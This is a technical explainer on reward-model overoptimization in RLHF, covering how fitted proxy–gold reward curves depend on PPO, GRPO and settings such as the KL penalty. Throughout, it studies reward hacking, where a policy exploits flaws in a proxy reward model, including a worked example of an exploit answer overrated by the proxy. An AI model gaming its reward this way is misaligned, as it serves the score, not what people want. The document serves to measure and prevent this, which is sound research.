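# How proxy–gold reward curves depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm and its hyperparameters

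## What the curves show and what counts as a recipe

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with that second model. The score only approximates what people want. If training goes far enough, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Since 2022, researchers have fitted short formulas to the rise and fall in answer quality, and they may want to use these formulas to predict when quality will start to fall in a new run.

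Suppose a team has such a curve from a set of small runs with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for this job. It is about to start a much larger run with a different algorithm, learning rate and batch size, and it wants to know when the model's real quality will start to fall. This kind of mismatch is common. The best-known curves come from PPO runs at mostly default settings, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models.

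### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance

A reward model is a language model that outputs one number instead of text. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If two answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 73%. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

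During reinforcement learning this score is the proxy reward, the quantity that training maximizes. The gold reward is the score that an experimenter takes as the truth and keeps away from training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, print an example with a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", at 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. (Single prompts are noisy. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the gold reward for this riddle was back at 0.55, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

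In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that writes the answers. The reference policy is the one that training starts from, for example a model that has already learned to follow instructions. KL distance measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. To estimate it, researchers sample answers from the trained policy, compute log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each, and average the results. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this sample-based estimate as the practical way to compute KL distance. Since KL behaves like a squared distance, the fitted formulas use its square root, d.

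Best-of-n, the simplest way to optimize against a proxy, requires no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL distance depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 nats with 60,000 samples per prompt.

### The experiment behind the curves

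Fitting a curve to gold reward requires measuring it at many points along many runs, and human labels in that quantity cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work, as the gold standard in place of humans. They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one, without adding noise. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored its answers with both reward models. In the main experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

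Gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning the fitted form is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n it is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain from moving away from the reference policy, and β sets how quickly further movement reduces that gain. Each method has its own pair of coefficients, and a β from one formula has no meaning in the other. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to that point. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed a third coefficient.

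Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Because of the exponential, small errors in the coefficients become large errors in the predicted reinforcement learning peak, which matters to anyone who wants to carry a curve from one run to another. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 1, the reinforcement learning peak is at a KL distance of about 55 nats. Lowering β by a tenth moves it to about 106 nats, while the best-of-n peak shifts by less than a quarter. The effect on gold reward is much smaller because the curve is flat near the top. With the lower β, a run that stopped at 55 nats would give up only about 4% of the best gold reward.

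Gao and colleagues also suggest a mechanism for each coefficient. They link α to random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random error, some of the optimization selects answers that the proxy overrates by chance, so gold reward climbs more slowly than proxy reward from the start. They attribute β mostly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Their fits are consistent with this interpretation, since larger proxies had a smaller β while one value of α fit all proxy sizes in the PPO runs, but the formula does not require it.

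In this design, the curve does not show how the gold model differs from real human intent, and the gold model and the proxies may share mistakes because they are the same kind of model. Researchers still use the design, with larger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gold gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For a fixed number of comparisons, the gain therefore stops growing past a certain KL distance. They compared best-of-n with a method that reweights the reference policy toward high-scoring answers, but did not compare reinforcement learning algorithms, so the team's question remains open.

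### How the algorithms differ

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are all policy-gradient methods. They sample answers, score them, and move the policy's parameters θ in the direction

g = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here aₜ is the token at position t, and sₜ is the prompt and all the tokens before aₜ. Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how much they let the policy change on one batch of answers.

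REINFORCE subtracts a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far in training, from the answer's reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends a variant for RLHF called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which samples several answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each answer's baseline. Neither method uses a value network, and both treat the whole answer as a single action.

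*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for robot control and video games. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, which for language models is usually a second network of similar size. The value function predicts the reward from each partial answer, so every token gets its own advantage. PPO also makes several passes over the same batch. To limit how far these passes move the policy, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, typically 20% either way.

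GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines it, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### What belongs to the recipe

A recipe, in the sense used from here on, is the algorithm together with all settings that shape the updates.

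| Setting | What it governs |
| --- | --- |
| KL penalty coefficient (λ) | How heavily training penalizes distance from the reference policy. The estimator of that distance belongs here too, as does the place where the penalty enters. |
| Learning rate | The size of each parameter update |
| Batch size | How many answers stand behind an update |
| Epochs per batch | How many passes training makes over a batch before it samples new answers |
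| Clipping range | How far a token's probability can move on one batch before its gradient vanishes |
| Group size | How many answers per prompt GRPO or RLOO compares |
| Sampling temperature | How varied the sampled answers are |

The proxy, its preference data, the reference policy and the prompts can also shift the curve, but they are not part of the recipe, so a fair test of a recipe holds them fixed.

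Published recipes differ widely. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in nearly all their PPO runs. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* used a λ of 0.04, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 64 answers per question, a batch size of 1,024 and one update per batch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a proxy–gold set-up that uses Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The experimenters chose λ for two of the four models by sweeping six values between 0 and 0.2, and the final values for all four span a factor of twenty, from 0.005 to 0.1.

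The same hyperparameter value can also have different effects in different algorithms. For example, a λ of 0.04 weighs KL distance against different quantities in PPO and GRPO. PPO for language models normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss, alongside rewards already standardized within each group.

The original curves include none of this variation. Gao and colleagues mostly kept the PPO defaults, and they warn that other hyperparameters may produce different trends.

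### Speed, stopping point and the curve itself

When a setting changes, the team with the PPO curve mainly needs to know which part of the prediction no longer holds.

Changing a hyperparameter may change only how fast a run moves along the curve. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, KL distance without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If doubling the learning rate doubled this pace and did nothing else, the run would reach its peak in half the steps, at the same d and with the same gold reward. The old α and β would still hold, and the team would need only a new conversion from steps to distance. This is easy to get because measuring KL distance requires only the two policies, not gold labels.

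A setting can also change the stopping point, the distance at which the run settles or its operators end it. The KL penalty did this in the same experiments, and its effect on gold reward resembled that of early stopping. The coefficients again carry over, but the team still has to find out whether the run settles before or after the peak.

The harder case is a change in the curve itself, where two runs at the same d have different gold rewards. The old coefficients are then wrong, and converting steps will not correct them. PPO and best-of-n differ in this way, since PPO uses far more KL distance for a comparable gain. This is partly because KL distance measures every change in the policy, including drift that raises neither proxy nor gold reward. A setting that makes updates noisier, such as a very small batch, could therefore lower the gain per unit of distance even though the proxy is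 the same. This is an inference from how KL distance works, and confirming it requires measuring gold reward.

Plotting gold reward against d helps show whether a setting changed a run's speed, its stopping point or the curve itself. If the runs fall on one line, the setting changed the speed. If one run follows the line but stops partway, the setting changed the stopping point. A gap between the lines that is larger than the spread between repeated runs suggests a different curve. A plot against training steps cannot separate a change of speed from a change in the curve, because the peak moves in both cases. Many settings will have several of these effects at once. λ could well slow a run, stop it partway and change its curve, and Gao and colleagues say that their early-stopping result may be particularly sensitive to the other hyperparameters.

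PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance. Two recipes can therefore reach different gold rewards at the same KL distance but roughly the same gold reward at a given proxy reward. A team whose KL-based curve no longer fits may still be able to use the relation between the two rewards.

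## Fitting a curve under one fixed recipe

Before the team asks whether its PPO curve holds for a different recipe, it should check how precisely the original runs determine the fitted α and β. If the uncertainty is large, an apparent difference between two recipes may be noise.

### Recording the recipe

Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings and concede that "it is possible that there exist different trends for other hyperparameter configurations". *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also used PPO with a simulated gold standard, but its policy was smaller, at 410 million parameters. Both groups published their settings, which differ a good deal.

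| Setting | Gao and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | Adam multiplier of 0.004 | 10⁻⁶, with cosine annealing |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 |
| PPO clipping parameter | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GAE parameter | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rollouts | 256 timesteps per rollout | 256 rollouts |
| Minibatches per epoch | 128 | not listed |
| PPO epochs | not listed | 4 |
| Sampling temperature | not listed | 1.0 |
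| KL penalty coefficient (λ) | 0, except in one experiment | 0.0001 |

(GAE is generalized advantage estimation. Its parameter sets how far PPO's advantage estimates rely on observed rewards instead of the value function's predictions.)

Gao and colleagues' table lists the learning rate as a multiplier on a base rate that it doesn't give, so readers can't work out the absolute step size from the table alone. They trained their proxies with an Adam multiplier of 0.0167 and a batch size of 64, and anyone who repeats the experiment has to hold these settings fixed as well.

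A run's exact settings are easy to lose. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, a method that samples pairs of answers, uses a judge model to pick the better one, and trains the policy directly on those choices. They could not recover the final settings of every run they plotted. The original description of the experiment gave limits of 512 tokens for prompts and 2,048 for answers, while the surviving launch script had 500 and 1,500. Teams that want to compare recipes should save the full configuration each run actually used, after all overrides, next to its checkpoints.

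### Checkpoints and KL distance

Fitting a curve requires many points along each run. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 PPO steps and evaluated the policy every 300, which gives 20 points per run after the start. Checkpoints evenly spaced in steps are not evenly spaced in KL distance. If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it roughly did in the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues, and the run ends at 200 nats, only two of the 20 checkpoints fall below 4 nats. A few extra checkpoints early in the run take little extra compute and show how gold reward initially changes.

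Keeping the weights also helps. A team that has saved only a policy's answers can apply a new gold model to them later, but it cannot draw more answers from that policy to get a better estimate of KL distance. The launch script that Raychev and colleagues retained saved sample answers every 10 steps but weights only every 50.

The KL estimate for each checkpoint adds up the log-probability differences over all tokens of an answer, so it gives KL distance per answer. Some training logs may show an average per token instead, and mixing the two changes the coefficients without any change in the run. Suppose d is c times the logged value d′. Substituting d = cd′ into the formula gives new coefficients:

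α′ = c(α − β log c) and β′ = cβ.

With answers of 100 tokens, c is 10, and a curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.40 becomes one with α = 0.79 and β = 4.0. Both describe the same run and the same peak. The fitted values also depend on the base of the logarithm (natural throughout) and on whether KL is measured in nats or bits.

Raw estimates should be recorded as well, even if the plots use smoothed values. Raychev and colleagues had KL values from a sweep over the strength of DPO's regularization, but a processing step had smoothed them before they were saved. Some of the saved values were negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, and the processing history for other plots was incomplete. They printed the values for inspection but declined to use them to derive a quantitative relation between KL distance and gold reward.

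### Scoring both rewards

Each checkpoint then answers a fixed set of prompts that neither the policy nor the proxy saw in training, and both reward models score the same answers. Wolf and colleagues used 2,000 held-out instructions. On one Nvidia A100, their full pipeline of four training rounds took about 35 hours per seed and configuration, and labeling the results with the 7-billion-parameter gold model added about 18 hours.

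The number of prompts limits the precision of the average gold score. If gold scores have a standard deviation of one and each prompt gets one answer, the standard error of the average is 0.05 with 400 prompts and about 0.02 with 2,000. Training seeds add further variation, which more prompts don't reduce. Aouad and colleagues evaluated on only 128 prompts but drew 8,192 answers to each, because best-of-n needs a large pool to choose from. Reinforcement learning doesn't, so it is usually better to spread the same number of answers over more prompts.

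The formula has no constant term, so we have to subtract the reference policy's average gold reward on the same prompts before fitting. Otherwise, the offset would distort both coefficients. Multiplying every gold score by a constant multiplies α and β by the same constant, which doesn't change the location of the peak. But because the coefficients depend on the scale, comparing α or β between recipes requires the same gold model and the same normalization for both sets of runs.

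Because the labels contained no noise, training did not calibrate the proxies to the gold model's confidence. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's output to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. This changes the proxy curve but not α and β for gold reward.

The gold model should be much larger than the proxy. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that a synthetic set-up can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model.

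### Pooling seeds

Two runs with the same recipe and different random seeds reach a given KL distance at different steps. Averaging them step by step therefore mixes policies from different parts of the curve, which flattens the peak. Wolf and colleagues avoid this by pooling on KL distance. They studied four rounds of iterated RLHF, each of which consists of collecting preferences, training a proxy and optimizing the policy. Within each round, they grouped the checkpoints from all seeds into buckets by KL distance and plotted the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each bucket. They used eight seeds for every configuration except one, for which limited resources allowed only four. Keeping the rounds separate is essential because each round has a new proxy and therefore its own curve.

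Buckets are useful for looking at the data, but fitting a curve to them has two problems. Only fast-moving seeds reach the last buckets, so a bend at the far end may come from a change in which seeds are present. A bucket can also hold several checkpoints from one run, which share that run's random variation, so treating them as independent makes the error bars too small.

A safer way to get error bars is to resample whole seeds. With eight seeds, the team draws eight at random with replacement, fits α and β to all checkpoints of the drawn seeds, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the fitted values includes the variation between runs. This estimate is still rough with eight seeds and very rough with four.

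### Fitting the coefficients

The formula R(d) = d(α − β log d) is nonlinear in d but linear in α and β, so ordinary least squares can fit it, with d and −d log d as the two inputs and no constant. This method needs no starting values, and there is only one best fit.

Dividing by d gives R/d = α − β log d, a straight line in log d. Plotting R/d against log d is a quick check on the formula, since no choice of α and β fits if the points clearly bend. The division inflates the noise at small d, so the plot is better for checking the formula than for fitting α and β.

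α is the gold reward that the fit predicts at a KL distance of 1 nat, where log d is zero. The curve's slope is infinite at d = 0, so points far below 1 nat can distort the fit, and it is worth repeating the fit without them.

Gao and colleagues tried two finite-slope alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation substantially worse. The other alternative, a power law d(α − βd^γ), fit best with a small γ. As γ approaches zero, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d, so the power law approaches the original form. The data thus favored something close to a logarithm even when the formula allowed other shapes.

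The same form has worked outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL distance. This is good evidence against the quadratic but much weaker evidence that the logarithm is right.

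A high R² is also not enough to choose between formulas. Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak gold reward of ten proxies against M, the number of comparisons in their training data. The fits in √(log M) and log M had R² values of 0.992 and 0.990, and a test on prediction errors could not distinguish them. Only the fits in √M and M were clearly worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. Formulas that fit almost equally well over the measured range can still give different predictions outside it.

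Proxy reward is harder to fit than gold reward, and Gao and colleagues were not satisfied with any of their attempts to model it. The best-of-n proxy scores look linear in d but curve slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. The gold formulas, when fitted to proxy reward, systematically underestimated it at larger KL distances for both methods. A team that needs the proxy reward at some distance should use the measured value.

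### Testing the fit at larger distances

A fit to the whole run shows that the formula can describe that run. The team wants to predict the curve at distances the run has not yet reached, which is harder. The natural test is to fit α and β without the points at the largest distances, then compare the extended curve with those points.

Gao and colleagues tested their formulas beyond the fitted range for both methods, but the best-of-n test was stronger. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so this was a true advance prediction. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and extended the curve into the rest. The held-out points did not affect those coefficients, but they may have influenced the choice of formula, which was made by experimenting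 with all the scaling curves.

Because the formula is already specified, a team can test its predictions on any new run of its own. The team fits the curve to the points before a cutoff, then compares the extended curve with the later points. The cutoff must be fixed before anyone looks at the results, and it should fall well before the peak, because predicting a peak that is already visible proves little. The spread between seeds is a fair standard for judging the error. If the extended curve misses the later points by much more than the seeds differ from each other, the formula does not extrapolate even within its own recipe, and there is no point in testing whether it carries over to another.

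### Where the peak lies

The peak location given earlier follows from setting the slope of the formula to zero, α − β − β log d = 0. With d* for the peak, this is

log d* = α/β − 1.

Putting this back into the formula gives its height:

R* = d*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd*.

KL distance is the square of d, so the KL distance at the peak is exp(2(α/β − 1)), which depends only on the ratio α/β. Adding 0.1 to the ratio raises this distance by 22%, whatever the ratio was before. A given percentage error in the ratio therefore shifts the estimated peak more when the ratio is large. Overestimating the ratio by 5% makes the estimated KL distance at the peak 28% too large if the true ratio is 2.5, and 49% too large if it is 4.

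The height of the peak is less sensitive to α and β than its KL distance is. When α/β is 2.5, a 1% increase in α raises the peak by about 2.5% and a 1% increase in β lowers it by about 1.5%, while either change shifts the KL distance at the peak by about 5%.

The formula also gives the cost of stopping in the wrong place. At f times the peak distance d*, gold reward is

R(fd*) = R* · f(1 − log f),

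in which α and β no longer appear except through R*. All curves of this family are thus the same curve, stretched in two directions. A run that stops at half the KL distance of the peak still gets 95% of the best gold reward, and a run that goes to twice that distance keeps 92%. Beyond that the loss accelerates. At four times the KL distance of the peak only 61% is left, and at about 7.4 times (e²) the policy is back at the gold reward of the reference policy. For the team this means that an error of a factor of two in the predicted peak is tolerable, and an error of a factor of four on the far side is not.

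### Runs that stop before the peak

Many runs end early, because of a KL penalty, a limited budget or caution. The fit will still return an α and a β, and these can be badly misleading. Take two invented curves, one with α = 1.0 and β = 0.40, the other with α = 1.07 and β = 0.50:

| KL distance (nats) | Gold reward with α = 1.0, β = 0.40 | Gold reward with α = 1.07, β = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
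| 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 0.65 |

Between 1 and 4 nats the curves differ by at most 0.07. The difference is largest at 1 nat, toward the low end of the range, where the formula is least trustworthy, and it falls to about 0.001 at 4 nats. But the first curve peaks near 20 nats and the second near 10. By 50 nats the first still has most of its gain, while the second has lost more than half.

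This happens because, over a short range of distances, a higher starting gain (α) with a steeper loss (β) looks almost the same as a lower starting gain with a gentler loss. Suppose the first curve is the truth and the team has seven checkpoints, evenly spaced between 1 and 4 nats, each with an independent error of 0.05 in gold reward. Under the standard least-squares formulas, the standard error is about 0.03 for α and 0.06 for β, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.93. The one-standard-error range for the peak then runs from about 11 to 38 nats. If the seven checkpoints are instead spread from 1 to 40 nats, which covers the peak, the range shrinks to between 19 and 22 nats. Real checkpoints from one run share some of their error, so the true ranges will usually be wider.

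Holding α fixed and estimating only β makes the short-run fit more precise. In the example, knowing α exactly would cut the standard error of β by almost two thirds. Gao and colleagues could hold α fixed across proxy sizes, but they found it constant within one recipe. If a new learning rate or algorithm changes α and the fit still holds it fixed, the whole change will show up in β, and the team will mistake it for a difference in overoptimization.

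Coefficients from runs that stop before the peak cannot be compared across recipes without error bars. A team with short runs from two recipes might find exactly these coefficients and conclude that the second recipe overoptimizes more because its β is a quarter higher, when the data might not support that conclusion. Because the errors in α and β are so strongly correlated, the most useful error bar is an interval for the peak itself, computed from refits on resampled seeds. If that interval is too wide to act on, continuing one or two small runs past the peak is probably the fix that takes the least compute.

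## Changing the KL penalty

If the team changes only the KL penalty coefficient, λ, its fitted curve has a good chance of still applying. The penalty acts on KL distance, which is the curve's horizontal axis, so λ may only change where on the curve a run ends. Theory supports this for policies trained to convergence. The evidence from gold reward is more limited, and the same λ can produce different penalties in different training code.

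### The solution of the penalized problem

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward. For each prompt x this problem has an exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

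*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, uses the formula to compare two outputs. The odds of the first against the second under the solution are their odds under the reference policy times exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ), where r₁ and r₂ are their proxy rewards. If the first scores one point higher, its odds are multiplied by 2.7 at λ = 1, 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Two outputs with the same proxy reward keep their original odds at every λ, even if one is good and the other exploits a flaw in the proxy.

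As λ falls, the solution moves along a single path from the reference policy toward the highest-scoring answers. Each policy on this path has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL distance. If another policy had the same distance and a higher reward, it would do better on the penalized objective, and π* would not be the maximum. The path depends on the proxy, the reference policy and the prompts, not on the recipe. So if every run reached its solution, λ would only determine where on the path the run ended.

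### A Gaussian example

Suppose the gold rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward r equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The proxy then has variance σ² = 2. Reweighting the answers by exp(r/λ) raises the average proxy reward by σ²/λ, at a KL distance of σ²/(2λ²). Because half of the proxy's variance comes from the gold reward, the average gold reward rises by half as much as the average proxy reward.

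| λ | KL distance (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The gold gain equals d, the square root of the KL distance, and it never peaks. The noise wastes half of the optimization at every distance, because it has the same size for good and bad answers and doesn't grow as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward if the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy's error is independent and either normally distributed or confined to a very small range. The fall in gold reward in their experiments must therefore have another cause.

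Gold reward peaks only if the proxy increasingly overrates the answers that the policy moves toward. As 1/λ increases, gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward among the current policy's answers. In the Gaussian example, this covariance is always 1. Suppose we add an exploit, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, with a proxy reward of 8 and a gold reward of −3. At λ = 1, the solution gives this answer about once in 900 times, and the gold gain is still about 1. At λ = 0.5, the exploit makes up 14% of answers, and the gold gain is 1.3 instead of 2. At λ = 1/3, it makes up 77%, and gold reward is 1.6 below the reference policy. The gold gain peaks at about 1.5, near λ = 0.58. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives a closed form for a finite list of answers and also attributes overoptimization to the mismatch between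 learned and true reward.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values far more often than normally distributed errors do. If the tail is heavy enough, Z(x) is infinite and the penalized problem has no solution for any λ.

### Predicting where a penalized run settles

At the solution, one more nat of KL distance would raise the proxy reward by exactly λ, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving further or less far. If proxy reward grows as k·d, its slope per nat is k/(2d), so the run settles at

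d = k/(2λ).

Halving λ doubles d and quadruples the KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so the team can estimate k from its training logs, without gold labels. The estimate has to use the proxy scores on the scale used in training, before any later rescaling. For the curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.40 from the previous section, gold reward peaks at about d = 4.5. If k is 1.5, the run would settle there with λ at about 0.17.

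This is only a rough guide. A run may end long before it settles, and real proxy curves bend at small KL distances. A value of k from unpenalized runs will probably also be too low, because some of the KL distance in those runs comes from changes that don't increase the reward.

### Gold reward at equal KL distance

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several values of λ, keeping the policy and the proxy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted both rewards against KL distance. The gold curves overlapped, although with larger penalties both KL distance and gold reward leveled off during training. In this experiment, the team could have reached any point on the gold curve by stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment.

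At a given KL distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. The theory predicts this, since the penalty discourages changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy reward. It would also predict some extra gold reward if the proxy's errors were like those in the Gaussian example, where half of every proxy gain is real. But Gao and colleagues measured no improvement in gold reward, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two rewards. They therefore set λ to zero in their other experiments.

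*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that if the proxy reward is higher at the same KL distance, training has learned a different policy. The gold model happens to score the penalized and unpenalized policies alike, but another standard of quality might rate them differently.

The team's fallback plan is to rely on the relation between proxy and gold reward, which changed less between PPO and best-of-n than the curve of gold reward against KL distance did. When λ changes, however, that curve stays the same and the relation between the two rewards shifts, because a penalized run reaches a given proxy reward at a smaller KL distance. A team that changes λ should therefore keep using KL distance.

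In this experiment, Gao and colleagues saw no reduction in overoptimization, measured by gold score, at a given KL distance when the penalty was higher. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's claim that a higher penalty does reduce it, though training may need more steps to reach the same distance.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters, and readers asked about the warning under first author Leo Gao's forum post announcing the paper. According to the replies, the researchers gave the warning mostly because they had some evidence that other hyperparameters did not produce the same behavior, although they had also seen it replicated in other environments. They were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. Their claim that the KL penalty was equivalent to early stopping meant only that the gold curves in the plot overlapped.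 One reader asked how far an early-stopped policy was from a penalized one when both were the same distance from the initial policy, but the researchers did not have that measurement to hand.

Elsewhere in the same thread, a reader argued that the equivalence should break down for very good proxies. If the proxy is almost identical to the gold model, a higher proxy reward at a given distance has to mean a higher gold reward too. The reply offered the guess that strongly penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same distance, and "those extra steps do something weird". It added that the extra proxy reward might come entirely from exploitation in those steps, and might disappear once reward models are good enough. If the reader is right, a large run with a strong proxy would gain gold reward from a penalty that did nothing for a small run. If the reply is right, the penalty would stop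 affecting either reward once the proxy was good enough. The experiment used only one proxy size, so it cannot show which is right.

Even when λ is zero, PPO's clipping implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which also slows the growth of KL distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why this implicit penalty seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one. The overlap of their gold curves may thus depend on PPO's clipping.

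### Tests that measure the end of a run

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) ran PPO with different KL penalties in a similar set-up. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxies had 44 million, and the gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each run lasted 3,000 steps and used the learning rate, batch size and clipping listed earlier for Wolf and colleagues.

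With a single proxy, a λ of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimization, and it significantly reduced gold reward. Coste and colleagues also trained against ensembles of five proxies, using either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these ensembles, a λ of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss of gold reward. The λ needed differed by a factor of twenty between a single proxy and an ensemble, which is a reason to retune λ after changing the reward model.

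These runs are compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, even though the penalty did prevent overoptimization here. Coste and colleagues judge a penalty by whether gold reward falls during the run and by its value after 3,000 steps. If λ works like early stopping, a large λ will keep the run from reaching the peak in gold reward, so gold reward will never fall, but it will end below the best value if the run stops too soon. At λ = 0.2, gold reward never fell and ended below the best value. The results leave open whether gold reward at equal KL distance depends on λ.

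Their KL axis would make that comparison difficult anyway. The usual estimate, the sample average of the log-ratio, can be negative, so Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the squared log-ratio, ½(log π/π_ref)². This is accurate only while the two policies are close. If the log-ratio of a whole answer is roughly normal, a true distance of k nats is estimated as k + k²/2, so 0.1 nats becomes 0.105 and 10 nats becomes 60. Applying the formula to each token and summing the results makes the error much smaller, provided few tokens have changed a lot. Either way, the team should not add distances from this estimator to a curve that it fitted with ordinary KL estimates.

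Most later tests also measure results at the end of the run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned the KL penalty separately for three model sizes. With the tuned penalty, reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 26.3% to 52.8% at 3 billion. Runs without any regularization mostly brought only a modest improvement. An unpenalized run could also end with a modest improvement because it had gone past its peak, so it would be fairer to compare the penalized run with the unpenalized run's best checkpoint.

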